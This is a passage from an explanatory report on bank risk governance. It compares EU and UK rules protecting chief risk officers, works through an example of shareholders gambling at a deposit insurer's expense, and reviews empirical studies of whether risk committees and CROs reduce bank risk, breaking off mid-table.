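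Investment firms include brokers, portfolio managers and trading firms that do not take deposits. The EU treats the largest and most bank-like of them as banks. The Investment Firms Directive has covered most of the others since 2021, and its requirements vary with a firm's size and activities.

The smallest firms are exempt from the directive's governance rules. To qualify, a firm must, among other things, manage less than €1.2 billion for clients, have less than €30 million in annual revenue and hold no client money. A firm that fails any of these conditions must have sound governance, and its board must approve its risk policies. It needs a risk committee of non-executive directors only if its assets have averaged more than €100 million over the past four years.

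A portfolio manager with €5 billion of clients' money and a small balance sheet may therefore not need a risk committee, while a trading firm with €400 million in assets does. This makes sense if the main danger is that the firm will lose its own money and fail, but less sense if a firm with few assets could do great harm to others.

A separate EU rule requires investment firms to have an independent risk function where this is proportionate to their business. A firm without one must show that its policies achieve the same purpose. The Investment Firms Directive does not repeat Article 76's protection for the head of risk.

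### Personal accountability in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the EU's rule on removal after leaving the bloc. Under *Risk Committee* in the Rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without the management body's prior approval. British banks usually have a single board that includes the chief executive, so the body approving the CRO's removal can include the person who wants it.

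The Senior Managers Regime has no close equivalent in American banking or in the EU directive. A parliamentary commission recommended it in 2013, after finding that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for failures by pointing to collective decisions or claiming ignorance. It took effect for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

At a bank that has a CRO, the post is a designated senior management function. Nobody can take it permanently without approval from the PRA, which needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator for markets and consumer protection. The bank must submit a statement of the CRO's responsibilities with the application and notify the regulators when the CRO leaves.

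The regulators can fine or ban a CRO under a "duty of responsibility". They must show that the bank broke a rule, that the breach was in the CRO's area, and that the CRO did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make senior managers prove that they acted reasonably, but dropped this before the regime began. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

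A CRO might discover that the bank's lending to property developers has been over the limit for three months. If the CRO stays silent and the bank turns out to have broken a rule on risk controls, the regulators could ask why the CRO did nothing. A written warning to the risk committee would help the CRO's defence. It would also make the position harder for the chief executive, who is a senior manager under the same regime and would have ignored a documented warning. Senior managers must disclose information that the regulators would reasonably expect to know, so the CRO may have to tell them about the breach if the bank does not.

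Personal liability also has drawbacks. It can encourage a CRO to write warnings about everything, which makes the serious ones harder to spot. Some good candidates may also refuse a job in which they can be fined for risks that other people take.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed to loosen the regime, aiming to halve its administrative burden. A firm could already fill an unexpected vacancy for up to 12 weeks without approval. Under the proposals, a firm that applied for approval within those 12 weeks could keep the stand-in until the regulators decided. That would help a bank whose CRO falls ill, but it would also let an unapproved replacement serve for longer after a dismissal. The Treasury also wanted fewer posts to need prior approval. The regulators planned to finish the first changes by mid-2026, with others to follow after legislation.

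### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who approves the appointment | Who can dismiss | Who must be told | Who is personally liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles (not binding) | Board or risk committee | The bank, with approval from the board or risk committee | The public and the supervisor, who should also hear the reasons | Nobody; left to national law |
| EU banks | The bank; at large banks the supervisor also assesses the candidate | The bank, with prior approval from the supervisory side of the board | The supervisor, at significant banks, under EBA guidelines | No special liability for the CRO; national penalties can reach individuals |
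| EU insurers | The insurer; the supervisor assesses fitness after notification | The insurer; no EU rule requires board approval | The supervisor, about new appointments and people replaced as unfit | As for EU banks |
| EU investment firms under the lighter regime | The firm | The firm; the directive has no special protection | No specific duty in the directive | As for EU banks |
| UK banks | The PRA, with the FCA's consent | The bank, with prior board approval | The PRA and FCA | The CRO and other senior managers, each for their own area |

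Under every regime in the table, the firm can still dismiss its risk officer if the directors agree. The OCC's guidelines for large American national banks also allow this. None of these regimes lets a supervisor veto a dismissal, although a supervisor who is told the reasons can put pressure on the bank.

### Whether the protections changed behaviour

No study appears to isolate the effect of requiring board approval before a bank removes its head of risk. Such a study would be difficult because the EU introduced the rule for all its banks at about the same time, together with new capital requirements and limits on bonuses, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Researchers would also miss the most interesting cases, since a chief executive who expects the directors to refuse will probably never ask them.

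The Senior Managers Regime has had more scrutiny, but the evidence is inconclusive. In an evaluation the PRA published in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The firms were answering their own regulator, however, and the survey did not measure whether they took less risk. The regime also covered Credit Suisse's London subsidiaries, where large losses on a single client in 2021 exposed serious failures of risk management.

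The regulators have rarely penalised individuals. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, about £82,000 over a failed computer migration. Both cases show that the regulators will pursue senior executives, but neither concerned a CRO who failed to challenge excessive risk-taking.

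Countries are adopting CRD VI late and at different times, which could provide better evidence. Supervisors in some countries will have started vetting CROs at large banks months before others, and researchers could compare how often CROs leave and what risks their banks take before and after vetting starts in each country. Lending changes slowly, however, so the gaps between countries may be too short to detect any effect on it.

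## How a committee or an officer could restrain executives in theory

A committee of independent directors could plausibly stop a chief executive from overpaying for a rival in order to run a bigger bank, since that risk hurts shareholders and both they and the directors would want to prevent it. A committee is less obviously a remedy when the chief executive bets the bank on property prices. Shareholders may want that gamble, because they collect the profits and others bear much of the loss.

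Managers left to themselves may be more cautious than shareholders want. Macey and O'Hara (2003), in *The Corporate Governance of Banks*, point out that a manager's salary and career depend on one firm, while shareholders can spread their money over many, so the failure of one matters less to them. Making executives more faithful to shareholders can therefore make a bank riskier. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026), in *Bank Governance*, argue that policymakers made the mistake of aligning executives more closely with shareholders after 2008, when they gave shareholders votes on executive pay and encouraged banks to pay bonuses in deferred shares.

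### Why shareholders and the public disagree

Lenders restrain most companies by charging risky borrowers more, writing limits into loan contracts, or refusing to lend. Banks raise about 90 percent of their funds from depositors and other lenders, who ought to be especially watchful, but deposit insurance removes most depositors' reason to watch. In the United States, the FDIC covers deposits up to $250,000 whatever the bank does with the money. Insurance has been very good at preventing runs, but it also lets a nearly insolvent bank keep attracting deposits when a manufacturer in the same condition would run out of cash. The premiums banks pay for this insurance have not fully reflected the risks they take. The 325 American banks that failed between 2007 and 2010 cost the insurance fund $79.3 billion, according to Becht and colleagues.

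Large lenders to a big bank are mostly uninsured, but if they expect the government to rescue it, they lend to it cheaply and ask fewer questions. Wishnick notes that this subsidy tends to be largest for banks that seem too big to fail.

Because of contagion, shareholders' interests would differ from the public's even without insurance or rescues. A failing bank sells its bonds for whatever it can get, which lowers the value of the same bonds at other banks and makes their depositors nervous. Companies that relied on these banks then lose access to credit. The failing bank's shareholders bear almost none of these losses. Armour and Gordon, in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), explain that courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses of this kind, and that a bankrupt bank could not pay them anyway.

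Armour and Gordon also think that most shareholders misjudge their own interests if they look only at the bank's share price. A pension fund that owns shares in one bank usually owns shares in hundreds of other companies, and a financial crisis would hurt them all, so the fund should want the bank to take less risk than would maximise its share price. This is a good argument about what diversified investors should want, but it does not yet describe how banks behave, because boards mostly judge and pay executives by the share price.

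### A bet that pays shareholders and costs everyone else

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes insured depositors 98, so its shareholders' stake is worth 2. The chief executive proposes a bet that will leave the bank with assets of either 110 or 84, with equal probability. If the bet wins, the shareholders' stake rises to 12. If it loses, the shareholders get nothing and the deposit insurer pays the missing 14.

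On average, the shareholders' stake rises from 2 to 6 and the insurer loses 7. The expected value of the bank's assets falls from 100 to 97. The bet therefore destroys 3 and moves another 4 from the insurer to the shareholders.

Now suppose the bank owes only 80. The shareholders start with 20 and end with either 30 or 4, an average of 17. They bear the whole expected loss of 3, so they refuse.

| | Debt of 98 | Debt of 80 |
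|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' stake without the bet | 2 | 20 |
| Shareholders' stake if the bet wins | 12 | 30 |
| Shareholders' stake if the bet loses | 0 | 4 |
| Shareholders' expected stake with the bet | 6 | 17 |
| Insurer's expected loss | 7 | 0 |
| Change in expected total value | −3 | −3 |

The shareholders favor the bet once debt exceeds 90, because their stake, which is the most they can lose, is then worth less than the 10 they could gain.

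Economists call this gambling for resurrection when a bank is close to insolvency and a long shot is the shareholders' best hope. In a starker example from Becht and colleagues, a bank has assets of 30 and debts of 30. It can spend 10 on a project with a 10 percent chance of paying 80 and a 90 percent chance of paying nothing. The shareholders should want the project because their stake is already worthless and they gain 7 on average, while the creditors lose 9.

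A director who is independent of management but loyal to shareholders would approve the bet at the bank that owes 98. Independence helps a director stop a chief executive from wasting shareholders' money, but it gives the director no reason to reject a bet made at the insurer's expense. Wishnick observes that the Fed took its definition of independence largely from securities regulation and stock exchange rules, which were meant to free directors from management's influence, not from shareholders' appetite for risk.

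Directors' pay has the same effect. In 2023 JPMorgan Chase paid each director $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in shares, and gave members of the risk committee another $15,000 in cash. At all the large banks whose pay Wishnick examined, risk committee members' basic pay had the same mix of cash and shares as other directors'. Macey and O'Hara (2016), in *Bank Corporate Governance*, note that depositors and the government have no vote in board elections, and expect shareholders to prefer a candidate who takes risks to one who avoids them. Few elections offer so clear a choice, but a director who regularly blocked profitable gambles could not count on shareholders' support.

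### How a committee or CRO might stop the bet

A CRO's mildest option is to tell the directors what the bet involves. This is enough to stop the bet if the directors have misunderstood it and would reject it once they knew the odds. For this to work, the CRO has to find out about the bet, measure its risk correctly and reach the directors before the bank commits, and the directors have to understand what the CRO tells them.

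JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses of 2012 show how the chain can fail at its first step. Traders had built up credit derivatives with a net face value of about $157 billion. The unit responsible for checking their valuations was understaffed, and the traders could influence its work. Senior managers later learned of these weaknesses but did not promptly tell the board's audit committee, and apparently nobody kept the risk committee informed, as Macey and O'Hara recount from the SEC's findings. A CRO with direct board access can tell the board what a chief executive withholds, but cannot warn it about a false price that the CRO believes.

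Delay can also restrain an executive. If a large deal has to wait for the next committee meeting, the price may move, enthusiasm may fade, or someone may find a flaw. This works only if the bank can't close the deal before the meeting. Banks can add risk much faster than most companies because they can make trades and loan commitments without building anything first, so a quarterly meeting will delay an acquisition but not a trading position. Delay is harmful when a bank has to act to stay safe. Lehman's chief executive could have raised more capital in the year before the firm failed, but he waited until June 2008 and then raised too little. A committee that asked for another month of analysis would have made that worse.

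The power to refuse the bet is stronger than either of these. The American rules do not give the CRO this power, although a board can refuse a deal itself or delegate that power to a committee. Whoever holds the power needs protection from dismissal and a reason to use it. At the bank that owes 98, directors who think they work for shareholders have no reason to refuse. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee, for instance, approved removing hedges against rising interest rates in the year before the bank failed.

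Personal liability could give directors a reason to restrain executives. If the CRO warns the committee in writing about a bet and the committee approves it anyway, the minutes will show what each director knew. That should worry directors only if a court or regulator would hold the decision against them, but American company law seldom holds directors liable for such decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts ask whether directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, not whether the decision was wise. Risk reports can therefore protect directors who approve a terrible bet, by showing that they were informed. Directors are liable for failing to monitor the company only if the failure is sustained or systematic.

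*The Corporate Governance of Banks* proposes a stricter duty for bank directors. Before approving a decision, they would have to find out whether it would threaten the bank's ability to pay its debts, make its returns materially more variable or materially reduce its capital. Creditors, including the FDIC, could sue directors who breached their duties. Armour and Gordon would make directors and officers liable to the bank itself after large losses, even if it survived, so that a government rescue would not remove the threat of liability. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, took up their idea and asked whether bank directors' duties should be wider, according to The D&O Diary. Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of their solution. Stricter liability could drive good candidates away, though Macey and O'Hara think this is a serious danger only where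 the legal standard is unclear or the courts are unreliable.

Finally, the CRO or a director could tell the supervisor. This is the only one of these methods that can work when management, the board and the shareholders all want to take the risk, because the supervisor represents the people who would bear the losses. The CRO needs a duty, or at least a right, to speak, and some protection from retaliation. The supervisor needs the power and the will to act, and SEC staff showed little will when they learned that Lehman was over its limit. Wishnick suggests that the Fed could require risk committee members to report their concerns about a bank's soundness, but warns that managers might then speak less freely to the committee.

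### Why a committee or CRO might make things worse

A board's toughness may also lead executives to tell it less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also helps the directors interfere. The tougher the board, the more the chief executive loses by being open. A board that is friendlier to management can therefore serve shareholders better, because the chief executive tells it more.

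A CRO with direct board access partly solves this problem by giving directors a source of information other than the chief executive. But the same problem may then arise lower down, because a head of lending who used to ask the risk staff for help with a doubtful loan may stop asking once those staff report everything to the board. This would fit the Senior Supervisors Group's finding that risk staff at the more troubled firms worked less closely with the businesses.

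*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) extends the theory to chief executives who can get private advice from AI. These executives need the board's advice less, so they have less reason to share information with it. In the model, firms respond by making their boards less independent to encourage that sharing, and chief executives become harder to remove. If this is right, the drawbacks of requiring independent directors will grow as AI advice improves.

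Another model, *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, finds that a chief executive who picks the directors may want more monitoring on the board than shareholders do, and that rules strengthening a board's compliance role can then do harm. This casts doubt on the assumption that powerful chief executives always want weak monitors. These are models of ordinary companies and their shareholders. They show that more monitoring can backfire, but not how often it does at banks, where shareholders and the public want different things.

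A bank may also comply symbolically, by setting up the committee, holding the meetings and keeping the minutes while its executives decide much as before. This takes little effort, and an examiner will find it hard to fault if the rules mostly prescribe procedure. Wishnick read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banking organisations under the Fed's rules and found that ten mentioned neither the bank's safety and soundness nor financial stability. Some charters go further. Under U.S. Bancorp's, the committee must, when necessary, oppose management decisions that could endanger the bank. A committee with a vague charter may still stand up to executives, but most of the charters offer little support to a director who wants to refuse a profitable gamble.

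Appointing a CRO could increase risk-taking if business heads became less careful. Suppose the heads of a bank's businesses come across ten bad loans a year and reject eight, so the bank makes two. After the bank appoints a CRO, they assume that catching bad loans is the CRO's job and reject only four. If the CRO catches half of the remaining six, the bank makes three bad loans instead of two. The OCC tries to prevent this through guidelines that make front-line units responsible for their own risks and link their pay to how they manage them. Whether bankers behave this way is an empirical question, and some studies have found that banks took more risk after appointing a CRO.

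### Limiting risk from outside the bank

Many scholars would rather leave boards alone and restrain banks from outside. They think directors should serve shareholders, and the law should stop shareholders from profiting at others' expense. The main tool is a capital requirement, which makes shareholders fund more of the bank themselves. According to *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026), the leading proposals after the 2023 bank failures included better supervision and tighter regulation.

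In the worked example, if a regulator limits the bank's debt to 80, the shareholders refuse the bet out of self-interest. This approach is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to know what the directors discussed or rely on the CRO's courage.

From 1863 until the 1930s, Congress went further and made the shareholders of a failed national bank liable for up to the par value of their shares, on top of losing their investment. Suppose the shareholders in the example had originally put in 10 and had to pay another 10 if the bank failed. At a debt of 98, the bet would leave them with either 12 or a bill for 10. That is an average of 1, less than the 2 they already have, so they would refuse the bet. Congress began to abolish this double liability in 1933, after it had ruined many small investors without preventing thousands of bank failures, and relied on deposit insurance instead.

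Capital requirements have a weakness too, because shareholders can look for a bigger bet. Suppose the bank owes 80 and the possible outcomes are now 130 and 64. The average is still 97, but the shareholders' expected stake rises from 20 to 25 and the insurer expects to lose 8. Regulators try to prevent this by requiring more capital for riskier assets. Macey and O'Hara argue that banks can and do choose the riskiest assets within each category, so they can still gamble while complying.

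Armour and Gordon add that executives who are rewarded for a higher share price may find it cheaper to lobby for weaker rules than to reduce risk. They conclude that it is "unsafe to rely on regulation alone". Wishnick gives a recent example. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed focused on higher capital requirements and did little about governance, then retreated from its capital proposal when the banks campaigned against it. Wishnick favors using several imperfect tools at once because nobody knows which will work.

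This argument is persuasive as long as the tools do not fail together. If a capital rule and a risk committee each fail to catch a dangerous bet one time in five, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail only one time in 25. But the Fed writes the rules on both capital and risk committees, the same banks lobby against them, and a long boom can make regulators and directors complacent at the same time. The chance that both fail could then be close to one in five. A CRO helps most by spotting what the regulator cannot see, such as a trading position that has not yet affected the bank's capital.

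Becht and colleagues doubt that regulators can set capital requirements high enough and resist lobbying. They suggest giving creditors and deposit insurers seats on the board and tying executives' pay to creditors' interests. An insurer's representative would vote against the original bet because it has an expected loss of 7, but another independent director chosen by shareholders might not.

Capital also affects how much a committee can achieve. At the bank that owes 80, directors loyal to shareholders will refuse the original bet once they understand it, so the CRO only has to explain it to them. At the bank that owes 98, the same explanation gives such directors a reason to approve the bet.

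## Comparisons of banks with strong and weak risk functions

Before the Dodd-Frank Act, American banks could largely decide for themselves how much power to give their risk staff. Some made the chief risk officer (CRO) one of their best-paid executives, while others had only a head of risk who reported to the chief financial officer. Studies comparing these banks found that those whose risk officers had higher standing generally did better in the financial crisis, but also that banks that appointed CROs later held more of the riskier derivatives. These comparisons cannot show whether the CRO caused the differences, because the banks chose their own arrangements.

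### A score for the strength of a risk function

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, gave 72 large American bank holding companies a score for each year from 1994 to 2009. These were the publicly listed companies among the 100 largest, and they held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli went through their public filings to establish six things:

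- whether the company had a CRO, or someone with an equivalent job, for the whole firm
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

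They combined the answers into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the answers so that a single number captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. This meant they didn't have to decide for themselves how much committee meetings should count relative to the CRO's pay. But the weights reflect which features tend to occur together, so a feature could get a large weight even if it did nothing to reduce risk.

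Most of the CRO pay figures are estimates, because listed companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in about a fifth of the observations. For the other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth-highest earner. The main index also leaves out whom the CRO reports to, so it does not measure whether the CRO has direct access to the board.

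In 2006, 96 percent of the companies had a CRO or an equivalent, but only 57 percent made that person an executive officer and 30 percent had a CRO among the top five earners. The differences in score just before the crisis therefore came almost entirely from the CRO's rank and pay and from the committee.

Ellul and Yerramilli focused mainly on tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured it as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which came to 4.7 percent over the whole sample. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher (about 0.3 points, a fairly ordinary gap between two banks) was associated with about 11 percent lower tail risk. The high scorers also had higher profits and stock returns, and fewer bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli estimated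 that a company scoring 0.3 points higher had bad loans lower by roughly 0.6 percent of its assets, a large difference given that bad loans averaged 0.8 percent of assets over the full period.

The link was weaker outside the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk about 5 percent lower the following year, equivalent to an average loss of 4.4 percent on a bad day instead of 4.7. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in other years, the difference was 13 percent. Without adjustments, score and tail risk had almost no correlation, because the largest banks tended to have strong risk functions and high tail risk. The result therefore depends on adjusting correctly for size.

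In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with high scores held fewer mortgage-backed securities issued without a government-sponsored guarantee, the kind at the centre of the crisis. In the 2012 text, this link is no longer statistically significant after they better adjust for the largest banks holding disproportionately more of these securities. They still found that banks with high scores had lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans. So there is some evidence that banks with strong risk functions made better loans, but little that they avoided these securities.

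Individual banks' scores matched their outcomes only in some cases. Corus Bankshares, a heavy lender to condominium developers, had the lowest score and failed in 2009. Citigroup scored below average and needed a government rescue. But Wachovia scored above average and was close to collapse when Wells Fargo agreed to buy it in 2008. JPMorgan Chase had the fifth-highest score and did comparatively well in the crisis, then lost about $6 billion in the London Whale affair of 2012. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a CRO at the time. Wells Fargo had the highest score and later had a scandal over its sales practices, a kind of risk that crisis-year share prices don't reflect.

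When Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment banks and other financial firms to the sample, including Lehman and Bear Stearns, companies that scored high on the index still had lower tail risk and better stock returns in the crisis. They also examined the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the risk committee separately. In the crisis years, higher relative pay for the CRO was associated mainly with higher profits, while a more active and experienced committee was associated with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. Over the longer period, neither was significantly associated with tail risk when they compared each company with itself over time. This makes it hard to say which part of the index a regulator should copy.

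### Whether the CRO reported to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) came closest to testing direct board access. It examined whether the way American banks had organised risk management in 2006 was related to their stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The full sample of 372 banks was much broader than Ellul and Yerramilli's and included many small banks. Only 13 percent had a CRO among their top executives, and 8 percent had a separate risk committee. Neither made a significant difference to returns.

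For 85 of the larger banks, Aebi and colleagues also found out whom the CRO reported to and how often any risk committee met. The table gives their estimates for these banks after adjusting for size, capital, ownership and other differences. Return on equity here means total profit over 2007 and 2008 as a share of shareholders' equity at the end of 2006.

| Arrangement in 2006 | Difference in stock return (percentage points) | Difference in return on equity (percentage points) |
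|---|---|---|
| CRO reports to the board | +24 | +10 |
| CRO reports to the chief executive | −28 | −17 |
| Bank has a risk committee | −31 | −24 |
| Each yearly meeting of that committee | +5 | +5 |

The differences between reporting lines are large. The average bank in this group lost 26 percent of its market value, and having a CRO who reported to the board was associated with a gain almost as large. Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest, because a chief executive who wants growth may give too little attention to a subordinate who warns about its risks.

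But only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of either result. The other 72 are also a poor comparison group, because they include both banks with no CRO and banks whose CRO reported to someone else. A CRO who reports to the chief executive would normally seem better placed than one who reports to the finance chief. Regulation YY requires the CRO to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive, which Aebi and colleagues did not test separately.

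On these estimates, a risk committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did as well as a similar bank with no committee. Regulation YY requires four meetings. The banks that set up committees probably had complicated businesses that did badly in the crisis, and a committee that met four times a year is unlikely to have done harm itself. Frequent meetings may also be a sign that directors were already worried. Even so, the result does not support the idea that having a committee is enough to protect a bank.

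Other research on committees is consistent with this. Mongiardino and Plath, as summarised by Aebi and colleagues, surveyed 20 large banks and found that most had a risk committee in 2007 but that most of these committees met very rarely. Stulz and colleagues found no sign that American banks with a risk committee had lower risk or better returns in the crisis than banks without one. Over the longer period from 2003 to 2018, they found that banks that had voluntarily set up a risk committee had lower tail risk but more volatile share prices.

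In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance and Investment Banking*, Afanasyeva, Lapina and Scherbina extended the study of reporting lines beyond the United States. They examined the 2011 performance of 29 investment banks: 14 from Eastern Europe, eight from the United States, and the rest from China, Japan, Canada and Australia. One year of results from such different markets is not enough to separate the effect of a reporting line from that of the local economy.

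Stock returns are also an imperfect test of whether a CRO protects the public, because a bank's shareholders can lose less than its rivals' shareholders while the bank still takes risks at the deposit insurer's expense. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that a bank with a powerful CRO might earn less in normal years. Shareholders might then press the directors to weaken the CRO during a boom, when restraint is most useful.

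### Banks that appointed CROs and bought more derivatives

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010, a period in which many appointed their first CRO. After an appointment, banks made more use of new and complex derivatives whose risks were poorly understood, but not of futures and forwards, which are older and simpler contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. If the banks had just been growing or trading more of everything, their use of both kinds should have increased.

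Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first concerns how CROs saw their job. Regulators wanted them to keep risk down, but an executive who only says no has few allies. According to the American Sociological Association, Pernell described CROs as having "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits by reducing the safety margin between a bank's actual risks and the permitted maximum. Their stated aim was to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit earned for each unit of risk. Derivatives helped because they let a bank adjust its risks precisely and move closer to the limit.

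Under this approach, a CRO can do the job well by the bank's own standards and still make the bank more fragile. Suppose a bank limits its potential loss in a bad month to $100 million and usually stays around $60 million. A CRO who thinks the unused $40 million is a waste of shareholders' money might help the trading desks use another $30 million. By the bank's own measurements, it stays within the limit, and its profits rise. But if its models understate the risk by a third, its true exposure has risen from $90 million to $135 million.

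In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Dobbin (2017) calls the second explanation "organizational licensing". The idea comes from psychological research on moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. Once a bank has appointed a CRO, other managers may feel that it has dealt with risk and become less careful themselves. Their carelessness would be a problem even if the CRO were excellent.

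Another plausible explanation is that banks already planning to take more risk hired CROs to help them do it. A bank about to build a large derivatives business needs someone who can measure the positions, reassure the board and satisfy its supervisor. The appointment would then come before the increase in derivatives without causing it. Ellul and Yerramilli's data offer some support for this, because banks with larger derivatives trading operations, less capital, and chief executives whose pay rose with share price volatility tended to have stronger risk functions.

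Holding more derivatives also does not prove that a bank is taking more risk. A bank can use a swap to bet on interest rates or to protect itself against them, and the amount on its books can look the same in both cases. Ellul and Yerramilli measured what shareholders lost on bad days, which is closer to the harm that matters. Both findings could well be right, because Pernell and colleagues studied the creation of the CRO post, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly studied how much power the CRO had. Appointing a CRO may have made banks more comfortable with complex derivatives, while banks that gave the CRO rank and pay avoided some of the worst losses.

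### Why these comparisons cannot show cause

A bank's caution may lead it both to empower its CRO and to take less risk. Suppose there are 100 banks and that CROs have no effect at all. Fifty are cautious and lose 10 percent of their value in a crisis, while the other fifty are bold and lose 30 percent. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones give their CRO a high rank. The banks with a high-ranking CRO then lose 14 percent on average, and the others lose 26 percent. A researcher who saw only the CROs' ranks and the losses would wrongly conclude that high-ranking CROs reduce losses by 12 percentage points.

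Self-selection can also hide a real benefit. If banks that take more risk hire powerful CROs to manage it, and those CROs reduce their losses from 30 percent to 20 percent, these banks will still lose more than cautious banks that lose 10 percent without a CRO. A researcher comparing the two groups might conclude that CROs increase losses. Self-selection could therefore make the results in Ellul and Yerramilli too favourable to CROs, and those in Pernell and colleagues too unfavourable.

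Ellul and Yerramilli looked for evidence of this problem in the Russian crisis of 1998, which caused heavy losses at many banks. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade and improved them no faster than other banks did. If banks chose their risk functions to match their risks, the ones that suffered most should have strengthened theirs most. The finding suggests instead that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that shapes both their business and their treatment of risk staff.

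The link between the score and tail risk remained in comparisons of each bank with itself in other years. Such comparisons remove the effect of a lasting culture, but not the effect of a change in culture. A new chief executive might promote the CRO and cut back on property lending in the same year, and the promotion would then appear to have reduced the bank's risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to isolate changes that a bank had not chosen for itself. Most banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. For each bank, Ellul and Yerramilli used the average improvement at other banks of similar size to predict its later score. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk, although the estimates were only marginally significant. The method works only if improvements at similar banks were linked to a bank's later risk only through its own risk function. This is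 doubtful, because in 1999 Congress made it easier for banks to combine with securities firms and insurers, which probably changed the business of large banks more than that of small ones. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk functions restrain banks, but also that banks' changing preferences affect both their risk functions and how much risk they take. They consider the two effects very difficult to separate.

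*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* avoids part of this difficulty by studying a legal mandate, which forced the arrangement on banks that had not chosen it. But this tests what happens when a reluctant bank has to create the post, whereas the comparisons in this section mostly concern banks that wanted a strong CRO or at least tolerated one.

### What gives a risk officer standing

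The comparisons are still evidence against relying on the CRO title. Nearly all the banks Ellul and Yerramilli studied had a CRO just before the crisis, but they fared very differently. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research on mortgage lenders, which found that loans defaulted less often when the lender's risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay. At Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage company, risk manager David Andrukonis tried to warn senior management about subprime and other risky home loans but could not stop them.

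However, pay and rank may only reflect the influence a CRO already has. A chief executive who listens to the CRO will tend to pay the CRO well, but requiring higher pay would not necessarily make a chief executive listen. Researchers have had to spend time inside banks to find out how risk managers gain influence.

For *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015), Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. They found that influence depended partly on personal connections with decision makers and partly on what they call toolmaking, which means adopting and reworking tools, such as reports and models, for others to use in making decisions. For example, a risk manager who helps a lending team build its planning forecasts will be in the discussion before the team settles on its targets, whereas a technically better report sent a week later can easily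 be ignored.

Risk functions also differ in what they offer executives. Some focus mainly on measurement, while others are more sceptical of numbers and give senior managers alternative scenarios and expert opinions about emerging risks. Which approach prevails depends on the bank's culture, and risk staff sometimes limit their own responsibilities as well as trying to expand them. A measure such as Ellul and Yerramilli's cannot distinguish a CRO who joins in strategic decisions from an equally well-paid one who mainly produces statistics.

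This kind of influence is in tension with independence. A CRO who works closely with the business lines hears about problems early but may come to share their ambitions, as the CROs in Pernell and colleagues' account seem to have done. A detached CRO is freer to object but may learn of problems too late. Field studies are good at showing how this happens in particular banks, but they cannot show how often closeness leads to better decisions or whether banks with influential risk managers lose less in a crisis.

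Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees, who consistently stressed direct access to senior risk staff and good working relationships with them. The chairs were describing their own committees, so they had reason to describe them favorably. Some chairs have tried to make the relationship depend less on goodwill. Banking Dive reported that when Lam chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or dismiss the CRO, or change the CRO's pay, without the committee's approval.

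## Natural experiments from the Dodd-Frank mandate

When Congress required risk committees in 2010, most large banks already had one and the rest had to create one. Economists call this a natural experiment because Congress, rather than the banks, decided which banks had to change. The most direct study found no evidence that a mandatory committee or chief risk officer (CRO) made banks safer. But only 14 banks in the study had to add a committee and four had to add a CRO, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

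### How a size threshold helps to find cause

Banks that choose their own risk governance are hard to compare, but a legal threshold removes that choice for some of them. Under Dodd-Frank, a listed bank with $12 billion in assets and no risk committee had to create one, whether or not its directors wanted it.

Researchers can then compare the change in risk at banks that had to act with the change at banks that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. The table uses made-up figures for the typical daily movement in banks' share prices.

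| | Before the law | After the law | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that had to add a committee | 3.0% | 2.0% | −1.0 |
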